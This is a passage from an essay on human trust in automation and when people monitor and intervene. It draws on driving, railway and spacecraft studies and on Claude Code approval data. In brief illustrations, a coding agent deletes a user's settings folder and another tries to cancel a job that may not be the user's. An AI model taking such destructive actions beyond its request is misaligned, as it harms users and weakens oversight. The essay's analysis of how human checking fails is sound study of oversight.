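People who put trust first reply that operators often have to act before they can understand the system. Lee and See argue that when a system is too complex to understand fully, or an unforeseen situation arises, people use trust to decide how far to rely on it. The signallers in Balfe and colleagues' study had at least five years' experience with ARS, whereas a driver who picks up a hire car with an unfamiliar steering system may have a few minutes to get to know it.

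More information doesn't remove the need for trust. The developer could see every command that her coding agent ran, but she had a document to write and at some point had to decide that she had seen enough. Signallers would also need some trust in the route preview at the junction. A signaller who had once seen it show one route and ARS set another might go back to watching the junction.

One result from the railway study fits this reply well. The signallers with the most quiet time were more likely to agree that they were confident ARS was correct when it made a decision they were uncertain about. They seem to have relied on something other than understanding in those cases, and it is reasonable to call that trust.

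A critic could answer that when people can't understand a system, designers should limit the harm from misjudging it. If the developer's agent had worked on a copy of the files and asked before deleting anything, she could have gone back to her document even if she barely understood the agent and didn't trust it much. This helps only where someone can undo or contain the mistake, and a passenger in a self-driving car can't undo a crash.

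### Where the two views lead to different designs

Designers who hold either view would make many of the same design choices. They would want a machine that behaves consistently, shows what it is about to do and lets the operator correct one decision without switching everything off. They would also teach operators when the machine is likely to fail, and would not want people to trust it more than it deserves.

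The two approaches differ on how to treat harmless faults. Muir and Moray's operators lost trust in a pump because of errors that did not affect the milk plant's output, so a designer who puts trust first has reason to fix a misleading display early. A designer who works from dependencies would first ask whether anyone needs the reading. If no one does, that designer would spend the money on a rarer fault that spoils milk.

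The two views also differ over measures that change how people feel about a machine without changing what they know or can do, such as a friendlier voice or a reassuring message after a failure. On the trust-first view, a designer has reason to try these measures when operators trust a system less than its performance warrants. An analysis of dependencies would not support them, because they do not help the operator see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do or direct it.

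The two views would also lead designers to respond differently to the signallers' neutral rating of ARS. A designer who puts trust first would ask whether ARS deserved a higher rating and, if so, how to raise it. One who followed Johnson and colleagues would not try to change the rating as long as the trains went through the junction in the right order and the signallers weren't setting routes that ARS would have set anyway.

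## The view that close monitoring is the right response to failure

A designer might try to reduce needless interventions by raising the signallers' trust in ARS or by giving them a better display. Other researchers worry more about people who intervene too rarely because they have stopped looking. In their view, the developer who began reading her agent's commands after it deleted a folder was doing her job, and if she made a mistake, it was that she hadn't started sooner.

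People can notice the time they lose by checking a machine too much, but if they check too little, they may notice nothing wrong until the damage is done, as happened to the crew of the *Royal Majesty*. A small, visible failure can therefore be useful if it leads someone to monitor the machine more closely before a large failure occurs.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is Dekker and Hollnagel's main example of a folk model. Researchers who study it treat it as a withdrawal of attention from automation that has been reliable. Automation bias means following a machine's advice without checking it against other information. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning (an omission error).

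Linda Skitka and colleagues measured omission errors in a 1999 flight simulation. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, a 2026 commentary on AI coding agents, reports that participants with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while participants without an aid missed 3%.

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain both complacency and bias in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. This makes complacency look less like laziness. The developer had a document to write, and she had handed over the database job so that she could stop thinking about it.

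### Wrong advice on a simulated spacecraft

Manzey's group in Berlin tested whether seeing a machine fail protects people from its next failure. In a 2010 experiment described in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life support system. The system ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. A red light then came on, and an automated aid offered a diagnosis. If the student accepted it, the aid carried out the repair.

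To check a diagnosis, the student had to click the relevant tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared. All the students had learned to diagnose the faults by hand and passed a test. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses.

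The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half the students had never seen it fail before, while for the other half it had also been wrong about the first fault. Within each half, some students had seen five correct diagnoses before the final failure and others had seen twenty. The table shows how many accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
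|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early failure seems to have made students much less likely to accept bad advice later, although the difference was only seven people. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the information they needed to check the correct diagnoses, against 92.0% for those who had not. The first group did this extra checking without taking measurably longer to decide.

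The students' trust in the aid gradually recovered as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but they continued to check almost everything. This result is encouraging for people who favour close monitoring, because it suggests that someone can regain trust in a machine and still check it.

Students who had seen twenty correct diagnoses did not accept the wrong one more often than those who had seen five, which does not fit the usual account that a good record makes people complacent. Among students with no earlier failure, those who had seen more correct diagnoses tended to accept the wrong one less often, though this trend was not statistically significant. The instruction to check every time may have limited how careless anyone became. Even the less careful group looked at more than nine-tenths of the information.

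Reichenbach and colleagues also asked the eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis what they had seen. Six had not looked at everything they needed. The other five had, so they would have looked like careful monitors in a study that counted clicks, but four of them could not correctly report what the displays showed. Three said the flow of nitrogen was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and accepted its advice anyway.

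The researchers suggest that direct experience of failures may effectively counter complacency. In an earlier study, the same group found that people who experienced failures during training checked the aid more thoroughly afterwards. An employer could therefore stage a few failures for new users instead of waiting for a real one.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

AI agents give people many chances to check their work, and some products have required these checks. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic,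 2026).

Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only those would approve 99.9%. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users were paying less attention, or that the agent was proposing fewer things they disliked. People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it, and another Anthropic study found that experienced users do this more often.

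The steps users take to avoid approval requests are better evidence that they want to stop checking. Anthropic reports that, by June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all approval requests.

The company also tested attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

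This is strong evidence that people approve requests without reading them properly, but it may exaggerate how often they would do so in their own work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers had not just seen the agent fail, so the experiment is better evidence of ordinary complacency than of how people behave after seeing a failure.

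### How many workers check AI output

Surveys suggest that many people also use AI's written work without checking it. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) includes answers from 837 UK workers who use AI. Of these, 44% said they usually or always check its output before using it, 31% sometimes, and 25% rarely or never. Yet 65% said AI had produced work with problems such as factual errors, missing context or invented sources. The true figure may be higher, since people who rarely check will miss some errors.

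In the same survey, 58% of workers said those problems had been a minor inconvenience at most, while 39% called them moderate or serious. Someone who uses AI to tidy up emails may have good reason not to check every one.

American workers describe themselves as more careful. In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, a survey of 1,012 employed US adults in December 2025, 40% said they review AI output every time and 25% most of the time. The other 35% split almost evenly between those who review it only when something seems off and those who usually trust it as it is. But 59% of the sample said they had not used AI tools for work, and Resume Now, which sells a résumé-writing tool, does not say whether those people answered the question about reviewing output. The King's College London figures are the better guide because they come only from people who use AI.

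Failing to check is not always a sign of too much trust. Desmarais (2025), reporting for Euronews on a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, says that most employees use AI regularly and admit they don't fact-check its results before using them at work, even though people do not trust what it produces. If so, lowering their trust further might achieve little. They may skip checking because they are short of time, or because no one has asked them to check. The advice to watch closely is about behaviour, and a manager who wants more checking may do better to allow time for it than to warn people about the machine.

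### How long people can keep watching

The main practical objection to close monitoring is that people cannot keep it up. In experiments between 1948 and 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock for rare irregular signals. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* recounts that their detection rate fell steeply within the first half hour and stayed low. The same commentary describes a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience with the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines.

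Frequent interruptions can make a system less safe. Software faults paused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, so often that operators had to press a key several times a day to resume treatment, and this became a habit. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses.

The students on the simulated spacecraft seem to be an exception, since they checked almost as thoroughly at the end of two hours as at the beginning. But their task was easier to sustain than Mackworth's, because a red light came on when they needed to look, only about once every six minutes, and they knew which readings they needed. A person can probably stay careful through 20 important decisions in an afternoon, but not through several hundred trivial ones.

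Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that users read plans before answering. It doesn't show that they are 13 times as good at catching dangerous plans, because people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. If the developer's agent had started by listing the folders it planned to delete, she might have caught the mistake with a minute's attention.

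Written work often has no such natural points at which to check. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on why checking AI output is tiring. Writers generally know when their own work is finished, but someone checking a machine's work does not know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what form it might take, so it is hard to know when to stop.

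### Failures that close watching misses

Monitoring helps only if the person can recognise the failure from what is on the screen. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. A user who read that command would have seen the cancellation they had asked for, with a plausible job name. To catch the mistake, they would have had to look up who owned the job.

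Users also can't always tell what a command does by reading it. If an agent writes a script and then asks for permission to run it, the request may show only the script's name. The user can read every request carefully and still learn very little unless they open the file.

More capable systems may make monitoring even harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in December 2026 that the leading models are becoming harder to oversee. If this continues, telling people to watch more closely will achieve less unless they also get better ways to see what the system is doing.

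### Vigilance and calibrated trust

Close monitoring can be compatible with trust. Most people who want designers to plan for trust want it to be well calibrated, as Kelly and colleagues did in their advice on air traffic control. A failure is evidence about how trustworthy a machine is. Someone whose trust is well calibrated should respond to that evidence, and will often do so by checking the machine more.

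A hypothetical calculation shows how strong the response should be. Suppose the developer thinks her agent is either careful or careless. A careful agent deletes something it shouldn't in one job in 1,000, and a careless one does so in one job in 20. At first she puts the chance that hers is careless at 5%. Then it deletes the settings folder. A careless agent is 50 times as likely to make this kind of mistake, so the chance rises to about 72%.

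Each job without a bad deletion should reassure her only slightly, because even a careless agent gets 19 jobs in 20 right. After 20 clean jobs, the chance that the agent is careless is still about 49%, and it takes 78 to bring it back to 5%. On these assumptions, she was right to read the agent's commands that afternoon and would be right to keep reading them for some time. She would also be right to relax eventually, which someone who valued only vigilance might never do.

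The calculation also shows why calibration depends on monitoring. The 78 jobs count in the agent's favour only if she would have noticed a bad deletion in any of them. If she goes back to her document and never checks, 78 jobs without a known problem are almost no evidence that the agent is reliable, and her trust may return simply because time has passed.

People can still disagree about when to stop monitoring closely. The students in Berlin kept checking after their trust had recovered, and this helped them because checking took little effort and the aid did fail again. Reading every command for months after one deletion would take a developer much more effort, and the testers' results suggest that she would be approving commands without taking them in long before those months were over.

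## Does loss of trust make people monitor and intervene?

The developer began reading her agent's commands after the deletion, but a loss of trust may not be the reason. The deletion also showed her that the agent could delete things, which is a reason to read its commands however much she trusts it. The failure may therefore have lowered her trust and increased her monitoring separately, in which case restoring her trust would not reduce her monitoring.

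Muir and Moray's correlation between distrust and monitoring fits either account. It also fits a third, in which people who watch a machine closely see more of its faults and so trust it less.

Designers need to know whether low trust itself causes monitoring. If it does, restoring an operator's trust after a harmless failure should free some of their attention. If operators are instead reacting directly to what they learned from the failure, a reassuring message may raise their trust ratings without reducing how much they check.

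### Driving under high and low risk

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured trust, takeovers and gaze during the same drives. Their 40 drivers had little or no experience of automated driving. Each made three simulated trips of about 15 minutes along the same 33 km of motorway. The car had conditional automation, which allows drivers to do other things as long as they take over when prompted. Drivers in the study could watch YouTube on a tablet and switch the automation off whenever they thought it necessary. Eight times per drive, the researchers asked them to rate their trust in the system at that moment from 1 to 7. Eye-tracking glasses recorded whether they were looking at the video or attending to the driving.

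The first drive was sunny and the car performed reliably. On the second drive it rained heavily, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers told drivers that half their payment depended on how the drive went. (They paid everyone in full afterwards.)

| Average per driver | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
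| Share of gaze on the video | 42% | 27% |

On the high-risk drive, people trusted the car less, took control two and a half times as often and watched less of the video. Even on the sunny drive, when average trust was near 6 out of 7, they looked at the driving more than half the time. People who report high trust may therefore still monitor the automation a lot.

Lower trust could explain the change in behaviour, but so could the conditions. A driver with money at stake or poor visibility has reason to watch the road even in a car they trust completely. Only the drifts towards the lane marking are evidence about the car. Ebinger and colleagues changed all three conditions together, so we can't tell from their results which of them affected trust and which affected gaze. They also compared the averages for each drive, so we can't tell whether the drivers whose trust fell furthest watched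 the road most.

Everyone drove the low-risk route first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order probably didn't produce their result, because trust tends to grow with use, so people should have been more trusting on the second drive. This is reasonable, but people may also have looked at the tablet less on the second drive because they were getting bored with YouTube.

### When the car swerves

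On the third drive the automation failed twice, each time swerving strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Half the drivers experienced this near the start and half near the end. Trust ratings fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, which was not a significant difference.

The drivers who had the early failures are more informative because the researchers could follow them for the rest of the trip. Their trust dropped after the first swerve, but it was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended and kept rising over the next two ratings. They watched the road more when the failures began, but this increase faded as quickly as it had appeared. By the end of the drive, they were watching the road about as much as they had at the start.

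Participants seem to have gone back to the video while they still trusted the car less than before. If distrust had made them watch the road, they should have kept watching until their trust returned. Perhaps people look up when a car swerves and look down again when the swerving stops. The swerve would then have both lowered their trust and made them look up, and the drop in trust would explain little about where they looked.

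This would matter for safety as well as theory. A fault that has happened twice may happen again, and a driver who is wary of the car but has gone back to watching YouTube is poorly prepared to respond. It would also cause errors in a car that tracked its driver's eyes and treated renewed attention to the video as a sign that trust had returned.

Trust could still be the cause of monitoring if drivers monitor only when their trust is below a threshold. Suppose that a driver watches the road whenever her trust is below 4, and that her trust drops from 6 to 3. She will look down again once it rises past 4, before it has returned to 6. Her monitoring would then return to normal sooner than her trust, even though trust controlled it throughout. To test this, researchers would have to estimate each driver's threshold and check whether monitoring changed as trust crossed it.

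The difference in speed may also result from how trust and monitoring were measured. Ebinger and colleagues had usable gaze data from only 19 drivers in this group. They averaged gaze over whole minutes but timed the trust ratings to fall 10 or 90 seconds after an event. A slow decline in watching could easily go undetected in such coarse data. The researchers say they can't tell whether trust and monitoring really recovered differently.

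### What people say and what they do

Earlier studies of trust and gaze have had mixed results. Ebinger and colleagues cite three driving studies that found a correlation between trust and monitoring, and two that did not. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* describes findings on the subject as scarce.

When researchers do find a link, lower trust usually goes with more monitoring. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust more often scanned the areas relevant to driving, while those with high trust spent more time on videos. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust across manual* (2025) also links higher trust to more looking at displays inside the car.

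For *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers’ behaviour*, Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022) sent a trust questionnaire to 90 people and invited the 20 most trustful and the 20 most distrustful to drive a simulator. The trustful drivers spent less time watching the road and more on other activities. But the groups' difference in trust existed before the experiment, and they may also have differed in other ways that affect how people watch the road. Fourteen of the trustful drivers were men, compared with six of the distrustful ones. The experiment also couldn't test whether trust affects intervention, because the researchers had disabled manual takeover to give everyone the same drive.

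Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research that correlated people's trust in automation with their dependence on it, which is close to what other researchers call reliance. The average correlation across people was quite low, so someone who trusts automation more than their colleagues do will not necessarily rely on it more. The replications of the milk plant experiment also suggest this.

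A low correlation across people does not rule out an effect within each person. Suppose Anna is a careful driver who rates her trust at 6 and watches the road 70% of the time, while Ben rates his at 4 and watches it 50% of the time. After a failure, both ratings fall by one point and both drivers watch the road for an extra 10% of the time. Each driver watches more as their trust falls, but a comparison of the two would show the more trusting driver watching more. Studies that follow the same people over time are therefore more useful here. Manchon and colleagues cite one by Hergeth and colleagues (2016), in which drivers who reported less trust monitored the road more. Monitoring also became less frequent as trust rose over the session.

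Following people over time shows that an event has changed both trust and behaviour, but not that one change caused the other. Behaviour also does not always follow stated trust. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) led some of their 42 participants to trust the system too much and others to trust it too little, then showed them 30 videos of takeover situations. The system was accurate 95%, 80% or 70% of the time, and both groups soon adjusted their stated trust to match, but their behaviour continued to depend on whether they had started with too much or too little trust.

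In that experiment, behaviour changed less readily than stated trust, whereas Ebinger and colleagues' drivers seem to have returned to their old behaviour before their trust recovered. The settings were very different, since people watching videos face no danger and control nothing. Still, anyone who believes that trust drives behaviour has to explain why behaviour lagged behind trust in one study and recovered before it in the other.

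The usual ways of measuring trust can hide such differences. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to the methods, explains that some researchers track eye movements and treat frequent looks at what the automation is doing as a sign of low trust. This avoids interrupting people with questions, but a study that measures trust this way can't test whether distrust makes people look more often, because the measure already assumes that it does.

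Researchers can make the same assumption about intervention. In *Do you trust me?*, drivers spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself but had an experimenter steering from the back seat. When the car later swerved to avoid a sudden hazard, most of them did nothing. Although the researchers had not given these drivers a trust questionnaire, they concluded that the drivers trusted the system. The drivers may well have trusted it, but they may also have been too surprised to act.

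Slow intervention is also hard to interpret. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, participants repeatedly drove with a system that worked reliably until it failed at the end of the last drive. Most of them (86%) intervened only after the car had passed a speed limit sign and exceeded the limit. They may have trusted the car and waited for it to correct itself, or they may not have noticed the problem.

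### Changing trust without changing the car

A better test of whether trust affects monitoring and intervention would change people's trust without changing the machine. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) came closest to this in *Introduction Matters*. They gave 40 people one of two introductions to the same automated car, one designed to promote trust and the other to lower it. Everyone then drove on a simulated motorway for 17 minutes, with another task to do between events. They could choose to take over on two occasions, and had to take over on another to avoid a collision.

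The introductions produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. Drivers in the higher-trust group looked less at the road and instruments and more at the other task. In the emergency, they took back control an average of 1.15 seconds later, long enough for a car at 120 km/h to travel about 38 metres. Six of the 20 hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the introductions had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 50.

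Both groups had the same automation, so different failures during the drive can't explain the difference in monitoring. That difference seems to have come from what drivers learned beforehand. Körber and colleagues' experiment is therefore stronger evidence that trust affects monitoring than a correlation would be.

But the introductions changed more than trust. FAAC's *Driver Research*, a simulator company's account of the experiment, describes how they differed:

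- **The video.** Both groups watched the same film about automated driving, but the lower-trust group's version ended with a person taking over from the car.
- **The written description.** The lower-trust group read that a takeover was possible at any time. The other group read that one was possible but unlikely.
- **The practice drive.** Everyone practised a takeover. The higher-trust group did so on an empty road, while the lower-trust group had to avoid a broken-down vehicle at short notice.
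- **Responsibility.** The introduction explicitly reminded the lower-trust group that they were responsible for safety at all times.

Any of these could make people watch the road without first making them distrust the car. A driver who has just avoided a broken-down vehicle knows what to look out for, and one who has been told that safety is their responsibility may watch out of duty. The difference in collisions is especially hard to attribute to trust, because the group that avoided them had practised a very similar emergency.

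It is unclear which group took control more often when takeover was optional. Realtime Technologies' *Human Factors Research* (2019), another simulator company's summary, reports that the lower-trust group took control 2.5 times more often, but the original paper's abstract reports that the higher-trust group had 3.65 to 5 times higher odds of overruling the car. The abstract may contain an error, because it would be odd for people who trusted the car more and watched the road less to overrule it more. Either way, the experiment is more reliable evidence about monitoring than about intervention.

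A cleaner experiment would give both groups the same practice and reminder, and change only something like the reputation of the car's manufacturer. Even this might not isolate trust, because drivers also use a manufacturer's reputation to judge how likely the car is to fail. If beliefs shape trust, as Lee and See propose, an experimenter usually has to change beliefs to change trust, and it is then hard to show that the beliefs did not change the behaviour directly.

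Körber and colleagues' drivers also had not lost trust as the developer had, but started with less of it because someone had warned them. A warning before the first drive may affect people differently from a fright during it, even if both lead to the same trust rating out of 7.

### Giving a coding agent more freedom

Outside the laboratory, researchers can often record what people do with automation but not how much they trust it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a large study of this kind, covers use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users then had to approve each action unless they turned on full auto-approval, and they could interrupt the agent while it was working.

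People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns.

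Experienced users checked fewer individual steps but intervened more often. This suggests that checking and intervening are not both simply signs of distrust, since they would then rise and fall together. Anthropic attributes the pattern to a change in how these users supervised the agent. A new user who approves every action can stop a bad one before it starts, so they rarely have to interrupt. Someone who lets the agent run has to stop it midway if it goes wrong.

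Checking every step and stepping in when needed are different behaviours, and a person can do less of one and more of the other. This complicates the idea that falling trust leads first to checking and later to taking over. A user may interrupt more often because they trust the agent enough to let it start work unsupervised. A researcher who counted interruptions as a sign of distrust could then wrongly conclude that the most trusting users trusted the agent least.

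Users' reasons for interrupting an agent also suggest that many interruptions have little to do with trust. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone, in 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about what they needed. Users who correct the agent may have lost some trust in it, but those who stop it because they have enough help probably have not.

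Anthropic did not measure trust, so its figures can't show that growing trust led people to manually approve fewer actions and interrupt more. The company suggests that the gradual rise in auto-approval reflects steadily growing trust, but it also gives other explanations. Some users may have taken time to find the setting they preferred, since the product began with approvals switched on. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input.

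Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the rise in interruptions among experienced users, which was measured as the share of turns interrupted. The staff may have come to trust the agent more, or the agent may have made fewer mistakes that needed correcting.

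The study is also limited as evidence about lost trust, because users who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product. A developer who stopped using the agent for good after it deleted a folder would appear only among the users with few sessions. Leaving may be the strongest response to lost trust, but it would not count as an interruption in any later session.

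## When checking the automation pays

Each check on a machine takes time and only some checks prevent a loss, so deciding how much to check means weighing the time spent against the losses prevented. The comparison works differently for a machine that fails by accident, at a rate that watching doesn't change, than for one that plans its behaviour around the chance that someone is watching.

### A break-even rule for a machine that makes mistakes

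Suppose the developer can either accept each job from her coding agent as it is or check it first. A check always costs her time. It helps only if the agent has failed and she notices, and it may lead her to interfere with a job that was fine. On average, checking pays when

*(1 − p)dL > c + pfI*

where:

- *p* is the agent's reliability
- *d* is the chance that a check catches a failure
- *L* is the loss from a failure that nobody catches
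- *c* is the cost of a check
- *f* is the chance that she intervenes needlessly in a correct job
- *I* is the cost of a needless intervention

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents, and the right side is the loss the check itself causes. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies the same kind of expected-value reasoning to whether a person or a machine should detect failures.

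As an invented example, suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of failures, and an uncaught failure wastes 50 minutes. She also intervenes needlessly in 5% of correct jobs, which wastes 10 minutes each time. Checking then saves as much time as it takes, on average, when *p* is 26/27, or about 96.3%. She should check every job if the agent is less reliable than that and none if it is more reliable. For someone whose trust matches the agent's reliability, this break-even point is the trust threshold.

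Over 100 jobs, the average costs are:

| Agent's reliability | Minutes lost without checking | Minutes lost with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | 159.5 |
| 90% | 500 | 245 |

When she checks the better agent, the checks take 100 of the 159.5 minutes and needless interventions take 49.5. The other 10 are the average time lost to failures she misses.

Checking the better agent wastes 109.5 minutes, while leaving the worse one unchecked wastes 255. If she doesn't know which one she has, she should check once she thinks there is more than a 30% chance that it is the worse one. But checking too little does not always waste more time than checking too much. Leaving a 95% reliable agent unchecked would waste only 52.5 minutes.

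### What moves the threshold

Rearranging the rule gives the break-even reliability as *(dL − c)/(dL + fI)*. Changing one of the invented numbers at a time has these effects:

| Change | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|
| None | 96.3% |
| An uncaught failure costs 500 minutes, not 50 | 99.6% |
| An uncaught failure costs 5 minutes, not 50 | 66.7% |
| A check catches 20% of failures, not 80% | 85.7% |
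| She intervenes in 30% of correct jobs, not 5% | 90.7% |
| A check costs 4 minutes, not 1 | 88.9% |

Whether checking is worthwhile depends heavily on how much time a failure could waste. In the hypothetical case where the developer suspects that her agent may be careless, the deletion lowers her estimate of its reliability from 99.7% to 96.3%. If a failure could waste 500 minutes, about a day's work, her estimate drops from just above the break-even threshold to well below it, and checking becomes worthwhile. If a failure could waste only 50 minutes, she is almost exactly at break-even and gains nothing by reading the agent's work.

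People who are bad at spotting failures gain little from checking, so they should check less. A manager who responds to missed errors by ordering more checks may therefore waste people's time unless the checks also get better at catching errors.

People seem to take some of these factors into account. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research on overreliance in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them.

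If all jobs were identical, the developer would follow the rule by checking either all of them or none, but real jobs vary in how much harm a failure would do. With a 99% reliable agent, she should check only jobs where a failure could waste more than about three hours of her time. With a 90% reliable agent, that threshold drops to 18 minutes. She would therefore check a growing share of jobs as her trust falls.

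Other models start by assuming such a gradual change. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2021) assumes that a supervisor becomes less likely to watch a robot as trust rises. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) proposes that the rate of checking grows with the square root of the shortfall in trustworthiness, so a shortfall four times as large only doubles the checking. Burgess bases this on an analogy with kinetic energy, which is a weak reason to expect people to follow it.

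### Redoing the work, and whose loss counts

The break-even rule assumes that catching a failure prevents the whole loss, but the person often has to do the job again. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) accounts for this in what it calls the verification surplus. The paper multiplies the benefit of a correct result by the chance that the worker gets the job right the second time, then subtracts the cost of redoing it. It multiplies that difference by the chance that the AI is wrong and the chance that the worker notices to get the value of checking, then subtracts the cost of checking. If each failure that the developer caught took her 15 minutes to fix, her break-even reliability would fall from 96.3% to 94.7%.

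In one model, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it without checking the result, or delegate it and check. A small difference in ability can change a worker's choice, so two workers who are almost equally good at checking may behave quite differently.

In the model, the worker's interests can also differ from the employer's. Suppose an agent is 98% reliable, and a failure loses the developer 50 minutes but does her employer harm equivalent to losing 500. She does best to leave the agent's work unchecked, but her employer would want her to check every job. As Huang and colleagues show, giving workers AI can therefore make some of them less valuable to their employer, even if they act rationally and judge the AI's reliability correctly. A more capable AI can make this worse by leading people who are poor at checking to delegate more. An employer that can observe checking could reward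 it directly.

Huang and colleagues use one clinician's diagnoses to show how to fit the model to data. They counted a case as correct only if the diagnosis matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 44.7% of cases right alone, the AI got 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's help got 39.5%. From these figures they infer that the clinician caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors, while spending 62% as long on checking as on making a diagnosis alone. That would be a very poor use of the clinician's time, but there were only 38 cases. The clinician with the AI's help got just one more case right than the AI alone, so the 9.3% could easily be far off.

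### When to do the job by hand

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses an AI agent that can act on a stored memory, verify it first, or not act at all. It proves that verification is worthwhile only in a middle range of stakes. Below this range, the agent should act without checking, because no result would change its decision. Above it, the agent should not act, because an imperfect check can't give enough reassurance to justify acting.

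The same reasoning applies to the developer. Suppose that her agent is 90% reliable, that her checks are as good as before, and that she can do a job by hand in 30 minutes. She now does this whenever a check raises an alarm, so false alarms cost her more. Her best choice then depends on what an uncaught failure would cost:

- **Less than about an hour:** let the agent's work stand unchecked.
- **Between about one hour and 21 hours:** check it.
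- **More than 21 hours:** do the job by hand without bothering to check.

The upper limit exists because a job that passes her check still has a 2.3% chance of being wrong. When a failure would lose her 21 hours, that risk adds an expected loss of about 29 minutes, nearly as long as doing the job by hand. A perfect check would remove the limit if it was quick enough.

Giving up on a machine may therefore be sensible when the stakes are high. If the developer feared losing a database with no backup, she could have been right to shut the agent down at four o'clock, even if it did most jobs correctly.

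### Where to check in a long task

An agent that books a trip or edits a set of images may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can make the later steps wrong too. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the whole task has only about a 35% chance of being right. A person who checks only at the end may have to search the whole record for the mistake and have the agent redo most of the work. But checking every step may take as much effort as doing the task without the agent.

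Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model for choosing when to check an agent's work during a task. They first watched eight people use AI agents. When something went wrong, people usually noticed a bad result, went through the steps from the beginning to find the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The model estimates how long each stage would take for every possible gap between checks. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected time.

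In a test of the schedule, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the schedule cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Intermediate checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late.

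The test probably overstates the usual saving. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, while the accuracy figures Zhou and colleagues used in their model imply errors in about two-thirds of tasks. A more reliable agent would leave fewer errors for people to find at each stop.

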